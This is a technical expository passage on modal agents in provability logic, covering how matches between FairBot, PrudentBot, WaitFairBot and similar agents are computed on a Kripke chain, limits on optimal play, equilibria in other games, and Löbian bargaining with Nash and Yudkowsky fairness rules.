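The computation can't always stop when the moves repeat, because the boxed formulas may still be changing. For example, an agent with the formula ¬□□□⊥ defects at worlds 0, 1 and 2, and cooperates from world 3 on. While it is still defecting, □⊥ becomes false at world 1 and □□⊥ becomes false at world 2.

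### The cost of a match

Mihaly Barasz and his coauthor Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes matches between modal agents, and Barasz and colleagues report that it checked their results. *A primer on provability logic* says more narrowly that they verified the examples in the paper. A program that computes individual matches can verify only examples, because a theorem about all rank-0 agents covers infinitely many matches.

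The primer raises the concern that provability in GL is PSPACE-complete, and suggests that the program may have been fast enough because the formulas were short. A better explanation is that we can compute each match along the chain of worlds. N agents have at most N² matches, and if the equations contain n boxed formulas, we need only worlds 0 to n. We compute each world from the one before, so the work grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Matches are easier than the hard problems in GL, whose letters could take any values, because the equations in a match determine the value of every letter.

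Designing an agent is harder than computing its moves. *Modal SAT* considers the problem of deciding, given two finite lists of modal agents, whether some modal agent defects against the agents on one list and gets those on the other to cooperate with it. The post states that its general version of this problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The post's author suspected that the problem is also in NP but had not worked out the details.

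### The matches of FairBot and PrudentBot

The table gives the first-named agent's move at each world, and the weakest theory in the tower that proves its final move.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | Worlds 2, 3, ... | Weakest theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | PA |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | PA+1 |
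| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | PA |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | PA |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | PA |

FairBot cooperates at a world exactly if its opponent cooperates at all lower worlds. This resembles a player in a repeated game who cooperates until the other player first defects, except that the worlds are not rounds and only the final move earns a payoff. At world 0, PA counts as inconsistent, so every search for a proof succeeds and both agents cooperate even with DefectBot.

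The last column follows because PA+n proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at every world from n on. So if a move settles at world n, PA+n proves it and no lower theory in the tower does. Barasz and colleagues show that PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and that PA+2 proves that it defects against CooperateBot. The table also shows that no lower theory in the tower proves either result.

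PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because PA+1 has no proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. Proving that no such proof exists amounts to proving that PA+1 is consistent, which requires PA+2.

Every agent in the table whose final move is C cooperates from world 0 onward. The formulas for FairBot and PrudentBot are conjunctions of boxed formulas, so an agent that defects at one world also defects at every higher one. If its final move is C, it therefore cooperates at every world, and PA proves that it cooperates. Defection depends on the absence of a proof, and proving it may require a theory stronger than PA.

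### PrudentBot with both searches in PA

As we saw, a version of PrudentBot that makes both searches in PA defects against a copy of itself. The chain shows how this happens. Against DefectBot, the changed agent's formula reduces to □⊥, as the original's does. If p stands for its cooperation with a copy of itself, then

p ↔ □p ∧ □¬□⊥.

| | World 0 | World 1 | Worlds 2, 3, ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its move against DefectBot | C | D | D |
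| □p | true | true | false |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false |
| Its move against a copy | C | D | D |

Both agents therefore get 1 instead of 3. PA could prove that the copy defects against DefectBot only if the copy defected at every world, but it cooperates at world 0. The original PrudentBot instead looks for a proof of ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥, which is true at every world. The copy's move at world 0 doesn't affect this implication, because the condition ¬□⊥ is false there.

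Against FairBot, the changed agent also defects from world 1 on, and FairBot follows from world 2.

A search in PA+n ignores the first n worlds. If PrudentBot makes its second search in PA+n, that search succeeds against any opponent whose defection against DefectBot has settled by world n. But the formula for PrudentBot's own move against CooperateBot becomes □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, which delays its defection until world n + 1. Proving this defection therefore requires PA+(n+1).

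The discussion under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes the same difficulty with a new version of PrudentBot. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot required a consistency assumption, and assuming consistency at the world where the match takes place was not enough, because PrudentBot's search concerns the worlds accessible from there. On the chain, world 0 is accessible from every world above it, and the assumption is false at world 0, so the assumption has to be part of the search itself.

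### The world where the agents actually move

Barasz and colleagues define an agent's actual move by truth in the standard model of arithmetic, the ordinary natural numbers. A closed formula is true there exactly when it is true at every world of the chain from some point on, so the move that the agent settles on along the chain is its actual move.

In the canonical frame for closed formulas, only the limit world has all these settled values. This world sees every number and itself, and it stops the frame from validating the Löb axiom. A modal agent's actual move is therefore its move at the world that stops GL from being canonical. Barasz and colleagues do not discuss canonical frames, but this connection follows from their definition and the description of the limit world.

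FairBot's safety depends on this world. FB(X) is equivalent to □X(FB), so "if FairBot cooperates with X, then X cooperates with FairBot" is the reflection formula

□X(FB) → X(FB).

All such formulas are true at the limit world, because PA is sound. At world 0, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot and is exploited. For any higher world n, the agent with the formula □ⁿ⊥ cooperates at all worlds below n and defects at n, so it exploits FairBot at n. So no theory PA+n proves, for every modal opponent, that FairBot is safe against it, although for any single opponent some theory in the tower proves that FairBot is safe.

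The same holds for any finite list of opponents, because we can go up to a world where all their matches have settled. Non-canonicity does not affect these results, because each move is equivalent to a closed formula, and every instance of the Löb axiom for closed formulas is true at the limit world. We could also delete that world's arrow to itself without changing any result.

### Opponents that never settle

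With infinitely many conditions, there may be no finite world high enough. Let S be the sentence "for some n, PA+n is inconsistent", and consider an agent that cooperates if and only if S is true. S is false, so the agent always defects. Since PA is sound, it does not prove S, so FairBot defects too.

The chain gives the wrong answer for this match. World k satisfies □ᵏ⁺¹⊥, which implies S, so S is true at every world in the chain and both agents appear to cooperate. S behaves like the infinite disjunction □⊥ ∨ □□⊥ ∨ ..., which is not a modal formula.

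Adding a limit world where S is false does not fully solve the problem. If the limit world sees only the numbers, □S is true there, and FairBot appears to cooperate with a defector. If it also sees itself, □S is false there and FairBot correctly defects. But the Löb axiom for S then fails at the limit world, as it does for p on the canonical frame.

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives another example, in matching pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails and one player wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. At each world, PerseveranceBot makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the previous world. It beats every modal agent, since every modal agent eventually settles on a move. PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent itself, because two PerseveranceBots in opposite roles would repeat a cycle of four worlds forever. For any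 finite list of opponents, a modal agent can copy PerseveranceBot up to a world N where they have all settled, and then stop changing its move. No single N works against all modal agents, because an agent with the formula ¬□ᴺ⁺²⊥ changes its move after world N.

Infinite families of agents that refer to one another raise similar problems. Barasz and colleagues require third parties to have lower rank to prevent an infinite regress. For a finite list, the calculation on the chain would work even if the agents referred to one another in a circle, because their moves would still occur only inside boxes. But an infinite family can contain infinitely many boxed formulas, and there may be no world by which all of them have settled.

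*Infinite modal combat* describes such a family, ProveCollatzBot, whose members cooperate with themselves only if they can prove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that we reach 1 from any positive whole number by repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. It is unsolved, so nobody can currently compute what ProveCollatzBot does.

The same notes describe TailBot, which would cooperate with exactly those opponents that eventually settle on cooperation. If TailBot were possible, then EpimenidesBot, which defects exactly when TailBot cooperates, would be possible too. Two copies of EpimenidesBot could never settle, because each would have to defect if they settled on cooperation and cooperate if they settled on defection.

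The behavior of some agents outside the modal framework is still easy to compute. EvenBot, which appears in the notes as an unfinished draft, cooperates only if its opponent first cooperates at an even-numbered world. No ordinary modal agent behaves this way against every opponent. The notes leave open whether a natural extension of the framework could include EvenBot but exclude agents like ProveCollatzBot.

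## Limits on optimal play and equilibrium among modal agents

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but worse against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. If the opponent can be any program, no agent does at least as well as every rival against every opponent, because for each agent X there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other agent. Barasz and colleagues compare this to earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini and David Canning about Turing machines that can read each other's code.

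An opponent that recognizes X by its code is not a modal agent. But Barasz and colleagues find three obstacles to usefully defining the best agent even when all the agents are modal.

### TrollBot

TrollBot (TB) cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

TB(X) ↔ □X(DB).

No agent can do as well as possible against both TrollBot and DefectBot. An unexploitable agent defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against that agent, which then gets at most 1. CooperateBot gets 3 from TrollBot, and the agent with the formula □¬p, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it, gets 4. This agent provably cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it. PA therefore has no proof that TrollBot defects, and the agent defects against TrollBot. But both this agent and CooperateBot get 0 against DefectBot, where defecting would have earned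 them 1.

Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents X and Y ever play differently against a modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. Suppose that X cooperates with an opponent W and Y defects against it. Some theory PA+n proves that X cooperates with W, and since PA+n is sound, it does not prove the same of Y. An agent that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W will therefore cooperate with X and defect against Y. If instead X defects against W and Y cooperates, we use an agent that cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent defects against W. So if two modal agents play differently against any modal opponent, each does worse than the other against some opponent.

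No modal agent can get both FairBot and the agent □¬p to cooperate, even though these opponents, unlike TrollBot, consider only how an agent plays against them. Each does cooperate with some modal agent, FairBot with CooperateBot and □¬p with DefectBot. But at world 0 of the chain every boxed formula is true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against all opponents. If that move is D, PA cannot prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects. If it is C, PA cannot prove that the agent defects against □¬p, so □¬p defects.

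### JustBot

JustBot (JB) cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

JB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The right-hand side is also the definition of FB(X), so JustBot always makes the same move as FairBot. Their code differs in that FairBot refers to itself, whereas JustBot contains a copy of FairBot's code and checks whether its opponent provably cooperates with that copy.

No modal agent can exploit JustBot. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent X, then FairBot also cooperates with X. Since FairBot is unexploitable, X cooperates with FairBot. A modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, so X also cooperates with JustBot.

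A program outside the modal framework can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it and gets 0. A criterion restricted to modal opponents therefore cannot rank FairBot above JustBot, although only FairBot is safe against all programs. If we admit all programs as opponents, they again include one that singles out X by its code.

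### WaitFairBot

A modal agent's formula has finitely many boxes, so it can look only a limited way up the chain. Barasz and colleagues exploit this with a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. Writing W for WaitFairBot with parameter K, its definition is

W(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W)).

On the chain, WaitFairBot defects at worlds 0 to K against everyone. At each later world it cooperates if its opponent cooperates at every lower world from K on. Since ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is true, WaitFairBot actually cooperates if and only if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates. It is therefore unexploitable, and an opponent can get at most 3 against it.

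Take PrudentBot against WaitFairBot with K = 1. PrudentBot first needs a proof in PA+1 that WaitFairBot defects against DefectBot. By definition, W(DB) is ¬□□⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊥). The second part is equivalent to □□⊥, so W(DB) is a contradiction and PrudentBot finds its proof. This leaves

PB(W) ↔ □W(PB) and W(PB) ↔ ¬□□⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → PB(W)).

| | World 0 | World 1 | Worlds 2, 3, ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaitFairBot's move | D | D | D |
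| PrudentBot's move | C | D | D |

WaitFairBot could first cooperate at world 2, but only if PrudentBot cooperated at world 1. PrudentBot defects at world 1 because WaitFairBot defects at world 0. Both agents get a payoff of 1.

A FairBot that searches in PA+2 would get 3, because it ignores WaitFairBot's defections at worlds 0 and 1. But it fails against WaitFairBot with K = 2. Barasz and colleagues claim that, for all sufficiently large K, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot. They only sketch a proof in a footnote, because the full version had grown too long.

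Suppose that X defects against DefectBot at world n of the chain and at every higher world, and let K be at least n. At worlds 0 to K, WaitFairBot defects against everyone, as DefectBot does. X's move at world K depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds, so X also defects against WaitFairBot there. WaitFairBot cooperates only with an opponent that cooperates at world K, so it defects against X at every world.

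The footnote's argument is meant to show that X also defects against WaitFairBot, but this is not true for every X. One counterexample is the agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot. But WaitFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the agent cooperates with WaitFairBot, which exploits it by defecting. The claim about mutual cooperation still holds.

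PrudentBot also fails against simpler slow opponents. *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. According to a reply in the discussion, this is true for formulas with no box inside another box, but not in general. The counterexample is the agent □□p, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable because PA is sound. Against DefectBot its formula becomes □□⊥, which PA+1 cannot refute. PA+1 therefore cannot prove that □□p defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against □□p and both get 1.

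Barasz and colleagues regard PrudentBot as "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet, and doubt that TrollBot or JustBot would arise naturally. This is a fair reply to those two examples, but it is less convincing for slow opponents, since □□p and the FairBot that uses PA+1 are hardly contrived. Barasz and colleagues do not rule out a useful definition of optimality, and suggest that agents slightly outside the modal framework might avoid some of the obstacles. One such agent would cooperate if it could prove that its opponent cooperates with it and is unexploitable, where unexploitability is a statement about all agents.

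### Searching in a weak and a strong theory

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot. *Yet more modal combat* proposes an agent that considers only its actual match, out of concern that a real opponent might notice something odd about the hypothetical one and act differently. A commenter objects that nothing in the formal model corresponds to this, because PrudentBot is only checking how the opponent plays in another match.

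The proposed agent, which another commenter calls ExploitBot, uses a weak theory W and a strong theory S:

1. If W proves that the opponent cooperates with it, ExploitBot defects.
2. Otherwise, if S proves that the opponent cooperates with it, ExploitBot cooperates.
3. Otherwise, it defects.

ExploitBot is meant to use W to detect unconditional cooperators, and to need S to prove that a more discerning opponent cooperates. If W is PA and S is PA+1, ExploitBot's formula is ¬□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → p).

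Some of the post's claims are easy to confirm. ExploitBot defects against CooperateBot, and it is unexploitable as long as S proves only truths. It defects against a copy of itself at world 0, where the weak search succeeds, and cooperates from world 1 on. So, as intended, PA+1 proves that the copy cooperates, but PA does not.

The post also predicts that ExploitBot will cooperate with a FairBot that uses a strong enough theory. Commenters point out that this fails if FairBot and W both use PA, and that in general FairBot's theory would at least have to prove that W is consistent. But no sound theory is strong enough. If FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof that PA can check, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and ExploitBot defects at step 1. But a FairBot with a sound theory does not cooperate with a defector, so both defect and get 1.

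The same argument applies to PrudentBot, which also cooperates only because certain proofs exist. A much weaker W, such as the version of Robinson arithmetic that the post mentions, does not help, because it can also check individual proofs. For a FairBot that uses PA, the result also follows from the theorem that rank-0 agents cannot get this FairBot to cooperate unless they also cooperate with CooperateBot. The post suggests a variant in which W and S are the same theory with different limits on proof length. The argument does not cover this variant, because checking FairBot's proof might exceed W's limit.

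Two ExploitBots with different theories can also fail to cooperate. Suppose the first uses PA and PA+1, and the second uses PA+1 and PA+2. The first cooperates only if the second defects at world 0 and cooperates from world 1 on. But at world 1 the second still defects, because its search in its weak theory, PA+1, doesn't check world 0 and so succeeds automatically. The first therefore defects from world 2 on, and the second never starts to cooperate. If both used PA as their weak theory, they would cooperate from world 1 on, even with different strong theories.

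### Modal agents in other games

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of a modal agent to any finite game. An agent for player i has one fully modalized formula for each of that player's actions, and GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas is true. The letters in these formulas stand for statements such as "player 2 takes action a", either in the actual game or in the game where a simpler modal agent takes player i's place. In the modal version of a game, each player submits such an agent and receives the payoff it earns.

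In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, which may be randomized. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can jointly change strategies so that some gain and none lose. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection and both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. In its modal version, FairBot against PrudentBot is a strong equilibrium. The post asks whether every game has a strong equilibrium in its modal version.

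Matching pennies shows that the modal version of a game may have no Nash equilibrium. In the ordinary game, both players choosing heads with probability ½ is an equilibrium. In the modal version, the players can randomize over agents, but each agent is deterministic. As we saw, for any finite list of modal opponents, some modal agent can beat them all by adjusting its reply until they have all settled.

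Suppose that player 1 randomizes over modal agents in any way. There are only countably many modal agents, so for any ε > 0, some finite list contains player 1's agent with probability greater than 1 − ε. Player 2 can submit an agent that beats everything on this list, and so win with probability greater than 1 − ε. Player 1 can do the same to player 2. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible. This is like a game where whoever names the larger number wins, since each player wants to keep adjusting for longer than the other.

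In the post's second example, three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins. If at least two propose the same division, it takes effect, and otherwise the coins go overboard. Whatever the strategies, some pair of pirates could gain by agreeing to split the third's share, so there is no strong equilibrium. Using modal agents does not change this, even if they can randomize. The post treats this as a real difficulty about alliances and from then on requires only Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. In two-player games, these are the same as strong equilibria.

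### Coordinating without a shared coin

Changing the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows what else randomizing over modal agents can achieve. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium, but they get only 2 each. If both players independently cooperated with probability 4/7, they would expect 23/7 each, or about 3.29, which is the most they can get by independently randomizing over fixed moves with the same probability. With a shared coin, they could take turns exploiting each other and expect 5 each.

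Modal agents can replace the shared coin. Player 1 chooses between X₁ and X₂ with equal probability, and player 2 between Y₁ and Y₂. If p stands for the opponent's cooperation, the agents cooperate under these conditions:

- X₁: □(¬□⊥ → ¬p)
- X₂: ¬□(¬□⊥ → p)
- Y₁: □(□⊥ → p)
- Y₂: □(□⊥ → ¬p)

At world 0, X₁ cooperates and X₂ defects. Since □⊥ is true only at world 0, Y₁ and Y₂ respond only to this move. From world 1 on, Y₁ copies it and Y₂ does the opposite. X₁ and X₂ ignore world 0 and, from world 2 on, do the opposite of what the Y agent has settled on. One player therefore always exploits the other:

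| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **X₂** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

Each player's expected payoff is 5. The post proves more generally that players who choose their agents independently can reproduce any joint probability distribution over moves in any finite game. Player 1 has one agent for each combination of moves and picks one at random according to the desired distribution. At low worlds, this agent's moves encode the other players' moves in binary, and from some world on it plays its own move from the combination. The other players' agents decode their moves and play them.

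This theorem does not make it rational for the others to obey. In the changed Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 could submit DefectBot, which exploits both X₁ and X₂ and gets 10. The post fixes this by using infinitely many versions of each agent, numbered 0, 1, 2, ..., each a tenth less likely than the one before. Version n of Y₂ cooperates only with opponents that every earlier version of Y₁ exploits, and the other agents have corresponding conditions. If player 1 submits an agent that exploits version n of Y₂, all earlier versions of Y₁ exploit that agent. With these probabilities, player 1 cannot expect more than 5 from submitting such an agent. The same holds for the other deviations, so the strategies form an equilibrium with an expected payoff of 5 each.

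The infinite supply is necessary. The post proves that in any equilibrium where someone expects a payoff above 2, a player must give positive probability to agents of unboundedly high rank. Otherwise, some agent X that this player uses would have the highest rank. To bring the player's expected payoff above 2, X must exploit some agent Y that the opponent uses. But the opponent could replace Y with an agent that defects against X and almost always gets the same result as Y against the player's other agents. The player has no agent of higher rank to punish this, so the opponent gains from the switch.

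### Agents that randomize their moves

The post then allows agents to randomize. Such an agent chooses from a finite list of probability distributions over its actions, depending on what it can prove about the other agents' probabilities. The probabilities must be algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, and the statements about them must be polynomial inequalities. PA can decide these inequalities, so we can still compute every match on the chain.

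This restores Nash equilibria in every finite game with algebraic payoffs. In matching pennies, each player submits an agent that ignores the other and chooses heads with probability ½. In any other such game, the agents can likewise ignore each other and play an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

The players can sometimes do better by adding a Löbian agreement. This is possible if they have an equilibrium in which each submits a single agent, but another plan, made up of fixed distributions over moves, would make someone better off and no one worse off. Each player can submit an agent that plays its part in the better plan if it can prove that all the others play theirs. By Löb's theorem, they all play their parts. If one agent deviates at some world k, the others then play their original equilibrium as though the chain began just above k, so the deviating player gains nothing. If the better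 plan is chosen well, no further improvement is possible as long as each player submits a single agent.

But players may still gain by randomizing over which agent they submit, as in the changed Prisoner's Dilemma. An outcome of that game is Pareto optimal only if the two expected payoffs add up to 10, which requires one player to exploit the other every time. Agents that randomize their moves cannot guarantee this, so the players must use deterministic agents. By the earlier result, a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in this game must therefore include agents of unboundedly high rank.

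The post leaves open whether every game has a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium when modal agents can randomize. Its author had hoped the answer would show whether modal agents are a good model of coordination outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. The author later thought it plausible that such equilibria always exist but sometimes require agents of unbounded rank, and was unsure how to interpret that.

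## Bargaining between agents that prove things about each other

In a Löbian agreement, both players look for the same plan. Many games have several plans that both players prefer to having no agreement, and the players may rank these plans differently. Choosing among them is a bargaining problem, though proofs can secure whichever plan the players choose.

When a game has a single Nash equilibrium, we call it the default. Programs X and Y can carry out a plan that both players prefer to the default if each plays its part when PA proves that the other does, and makes its default move otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call this a Löbian circle. It works for every such plan, so the players only have to select a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes. If a game has several equilibria or none, the players first need another way to fix the default. The modal version of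 matching pennies in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* has none.

Suppose the default gives both players 0, and two plans give them (2, 3) and (3, 2), with X's payoff first. With a shared source of randomness, the players can also reach any weighted average of these three outcomes. The feasible set is a triangle, and its Pareto frontier is the edge from (2, 3) to (3, 2), where the payoffs add up to 5.

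If X insists on (3, 2) and Y on (2, 3), both get nothing. At world 0 of the chain, both searches succeed and each program plays its part in its own favourite plan. At world 1, X's search fails because Y did not play its part in (3, 2) at world 0, and Y's search fails for the corresponding reason. From then on, both make their default moves. X could offer several plans in order of preference, but an opponent that reads X's program would agree only to the one best for itself.

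### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash proposed in 1950 that the players should choose the feasible outcome with the largest product of their gains over the default. If the default is at (0, 0), this product is the area of the rectangle with opposite corners at the default and the outcome. In the example, the product is 6 at either end of the frontier and 6.25 in the middle, so the Nash solution gives each player 2.5.

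Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions. It is Pareto optimal, it treats players in symmetric positions alike, it does not change if we remove outcomes that the players would not have chosen anyway, and it does not depend on the units used for each player's payoffs. The last condition matters because doubling all of a player's payoffs leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. If we double X's payoffs, the product doubles everywhere and is still largest at the same outcome. A rule that gives both players equal payoffs fails this condition, because the outcome (2.5, 2.5) becomes (5, 2.5), which the rule would not choose.

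Other theorists have proposed other definitions of a fair outcome, so a program cannot assume that its opponent uses Nash's. Averaging the outcomes that the two programs call fair is a poor remedy because it rewards exaggeration. If Y considers (2.5, 2.5) fair and X claims that (3, 2) is fair, the average is (2.75, 2.25), which gives X an extra 0.25.

### Yudkowsky's rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* takes a definition of fairness as given and discusses how to deal with someone who has a different one. In his example, two programs play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation in all four rounds therefore gives each player 12 points,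 and mutual defection gives each player 8. Suppose your opponent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth if you cooperate in all four, and will otherwise always defect. Accepting this offer gives you 9 points and your opponent 14. That is one point more for you than mutual defection, but if your program accepts the offer, everyone who reads it will offer you only this.

Refusing every outcome except (12, 12) would be too strict, because your opponent may honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose it considers (10.5, 13) fair, which is the average of (12, 12) and (9, 14). (Yudkowsky uses (11, 13), but that is impossible because the payoffs add up to 24 only if both players cooperate in all four rounds, which gives (12, 12).) You can still accept (10, 11), because your opponent gets less than the 12 you think it deserves and so gains nothing by disagreeing with you. It can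 accept for the same reason, since you get less than the 10.5 it considers fair for you.

In the simplest version of the rule, a player accepts any feasible outcome that gives its opponent no more than the opponent would get at the outcome the player considers fair. These outcomes form the player's fairness set. If each player's idea of fairness favours that player, the two fairness sets overlap, and the best point in the overlap gives each player exactly what the other considers fair for it. With two players, this point is always feasible because it lies in the triangle formed by the default and the two fair outcomes. Stuart Armstrong stated this version of the rule in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post.

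In our example, suppose X considers (3, 2) fair and Y considers (2, 3) fair. X accepts outcomes that give Y at most 2, and Y accepts outcomes that give X at most 2. They settle on (2, 2), which they can reach by playing each of the two plans with probability 2/5 and the default with probability 1/5. Each gets 0.5 less than the Nash solution would have given them.

Suppose X now lowers its claim to (2.5, 2.5). Y still accepts only outcomes that give X at most 2, so the result is (2, 2.5). X gets the same payoff as it did with its larger claim, and Y gets half a point more. In general, Y's idea of fairness limits X's payoff, while X's own claim limits only Y's payoff.

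### Why the rule needs a penalty

But X didn't lose anything by making the larger claim either. Critics in the discussion pointed out that the outcome is then arbitrary, because an opponent that doesn't care which of two claims it makes might choose the one that hurts you more. They called agents that break ties this way "pirates". Since you would lose nothing by making a larger claim, you could even threaten to make one unless your opponent offers you better terms. Armstrong agreed but replied that every system allows threats. Even if a coin toss decides who dictates the outcome, each player can promise to be a kinder dictator in return for the same promise.

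In Yudkowsky's own version, you impose a small penalty by letting your opponent have less as the bargain gets worse for you. He gives the sequence (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with your payoff first. The penalty has to reduce your opponent's final payoff, taking its other opportunities into account. For example, a buyer who gets a lower price on half the quantity loses nothing if another seller next door makes the same offer for the other half.

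Suppose that in our example each player lowers the other's limit by 0.1 for every point that its own payoff falls short of what it considers fair. If both consider (2.5, 2.5) fair, they get it. If X instead claims that (3, 2) is fair, the outcome is about (2.44, 1.94), so X gets 1/18 of a point less by exaggerating.

Whether this is enough depends on the other agents X may meet. Some might be exploitable and accept (3, 2) from an agent that claims it, but settle at (2.5, 2.5) with an honest one. By exaggerating, X gains half a point against each of these and loses 1/18 against everyone else, so it does better on average if more than one in ten opponents are exploitable. Without a penalty, a single exploitable opponent would be enough to make exaggerating the better choice. Yudkowsky worried that everyone would then exaggerate and destroy a lot of value whenever two exaggerators met. In our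 example, two exaggerators get 2 each without the penalty and about 1.89 each with it.

A steeper penalty deters more exaggeration but wastes more when two agents honestly disagree. One critic called the penalty a form of blackmail and argued that it could shrink to almost nothing between agents that can read each other's code perfectly. The modal construction omits the penalty for simplicity.

### Modal bargaining agents

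A modal agent can search for only finitely many proofs, so we first replace the feasible set with a grid. We draw a line for each payoff that a player can get from an unrandomized outcome on the Pareto frontier, and keep the feasible points where these lines cross. In the example, the lines are at 2 and 3 for each player, and the feasible crossing points are (3, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 2).

The agents also need to know which outcome to try first. Benja Fallenstein, a coauthor of Barasz, suggested giving them a shared ordering of the grid points. A point's level is the number of grid lines we cross to reach it from the default, counting both directions, so (3, 2) and (2, 3) have level 3 and (2, 2) has level 2. Higher levels must come first, but points of the same level can come in any order. Each agent goes through the list, skipping outcomes outside its fairness set. For the Nth outcome on the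 shared list, it searches in PA+N for a proof that its opponent settles on that outcome, and settles on it too if it finds one. If every search fails, it plays the default.

Let the outcomes be ordered (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2). X searches in PA+1 for a proof of agreement on the first outcome and in PA+3 for a proof of agreement on the third. Y searches in PA+2 for a proof of agreement on the second and in PA+3 for a proof of agreement on the third. A search in PA+N ignores the first N worlds of the chain, so it succeeds automatically up to world N.

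| | Worlds 0 and 1 | World 2 | Worlds 3, 4, ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| X settles on | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Y settles on | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |

X gives up on (3, 2) at world 2, because Y did not settle on it at world 1. At world 3, Y gives up on (2, 3) and both agents settle on (2, 2). At every later world, each finds that the other has settled on (2, 2).

The same thing happens with longer lists. Suppose the Nth outcome is the first that both agents accept. For any earlier outcome, at least one agent never settles on it, so the other agent's search for it fails as soon as that search has a world to check. By world N all the earlier searches have failed. Both agents then settle on the Nth outcome and never leave it. If each agent has an idea of fairness that favours itself, this outcome is the best point in the overlap of their fairness sets, because every other grid point in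 the overlap has a lower level.

The agents must search for the same outcome in the same theory. Suppose X first searches for a proof in PA that they agree on (3, 2), and then for a proof in PA+1 that they agree on (2, 2). Y accepts only (2, 2) and searches for a proof of it in PA. To prove that X settles on (2, 2), PA would have to prove that X's first search, also in PA, fails. But PA cannot prove that anything is unprovable in PA. Y therefore plays the default, and so does X, although both would have accepted (2, 2). If Y searches in PA+1 instead, they agree on (2, 2).

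### When two outcomes need the same move

The table assumes the injectivity condition, which requires an agent to make a different move for each outcome on its list, so that its move reveals which outcome it has settled on.

Suppose instead that each agent announces only the payoff it claims for itself. X then claims 2 both at (2, 3) and at (2, 2). The agents behave as before until world 2, where X claims 2 because it has moved on to (2, 2). At world 3, Y's search for agreement on (2, 3) checks whether X claimed 2 at world 2. X did, so Y continues to claim 3. X was looking for a claim of 2 from Y, so it gives up at world 4 and plays the default. Y's searches then fail too, and from world 5 on both get 0. Both agents used the correct proof levels and would have accepted some common outcome, but Y mistook X's agreement to one outcome for agreement to another.

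Announcing the outcome itself avoids the problem. If the game's moves are fixed in advance, the players may have to choose slightly different randomized moves for different outcomes.

### Bargaining without a grid

A commenter on the modal construction proposed a scheme that needs less prior agreement. Each agent claims a payoff for itself, and both get 0 if the two claims are not feasible together. The agents share a decreasing list of m products of payoffs, ending in 0, instead of an ordered list of outcomes. For each product, an agent finds the outcome on the boundary of its fairness set that has that product.

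For X, the products 6, 4 and 0 correspond to the outcomes (3, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 0). Before bargaining over these outcomes, X checks whether Y would let it have more than its fair share of 3. It tries 9, 4.5 and 3, which are 3/1, 3/2 and 3/3 times that share. At each step, X needs a proof that Y claims at most 2 and that the two claims are feasible together.

| Theory | X's claim if the search succeeds | Result |
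|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | 9 | Fails, because no outcome gives X 9 |
| PA+2 | 4.5 | Fails, because no outcome gives X 4.5 |
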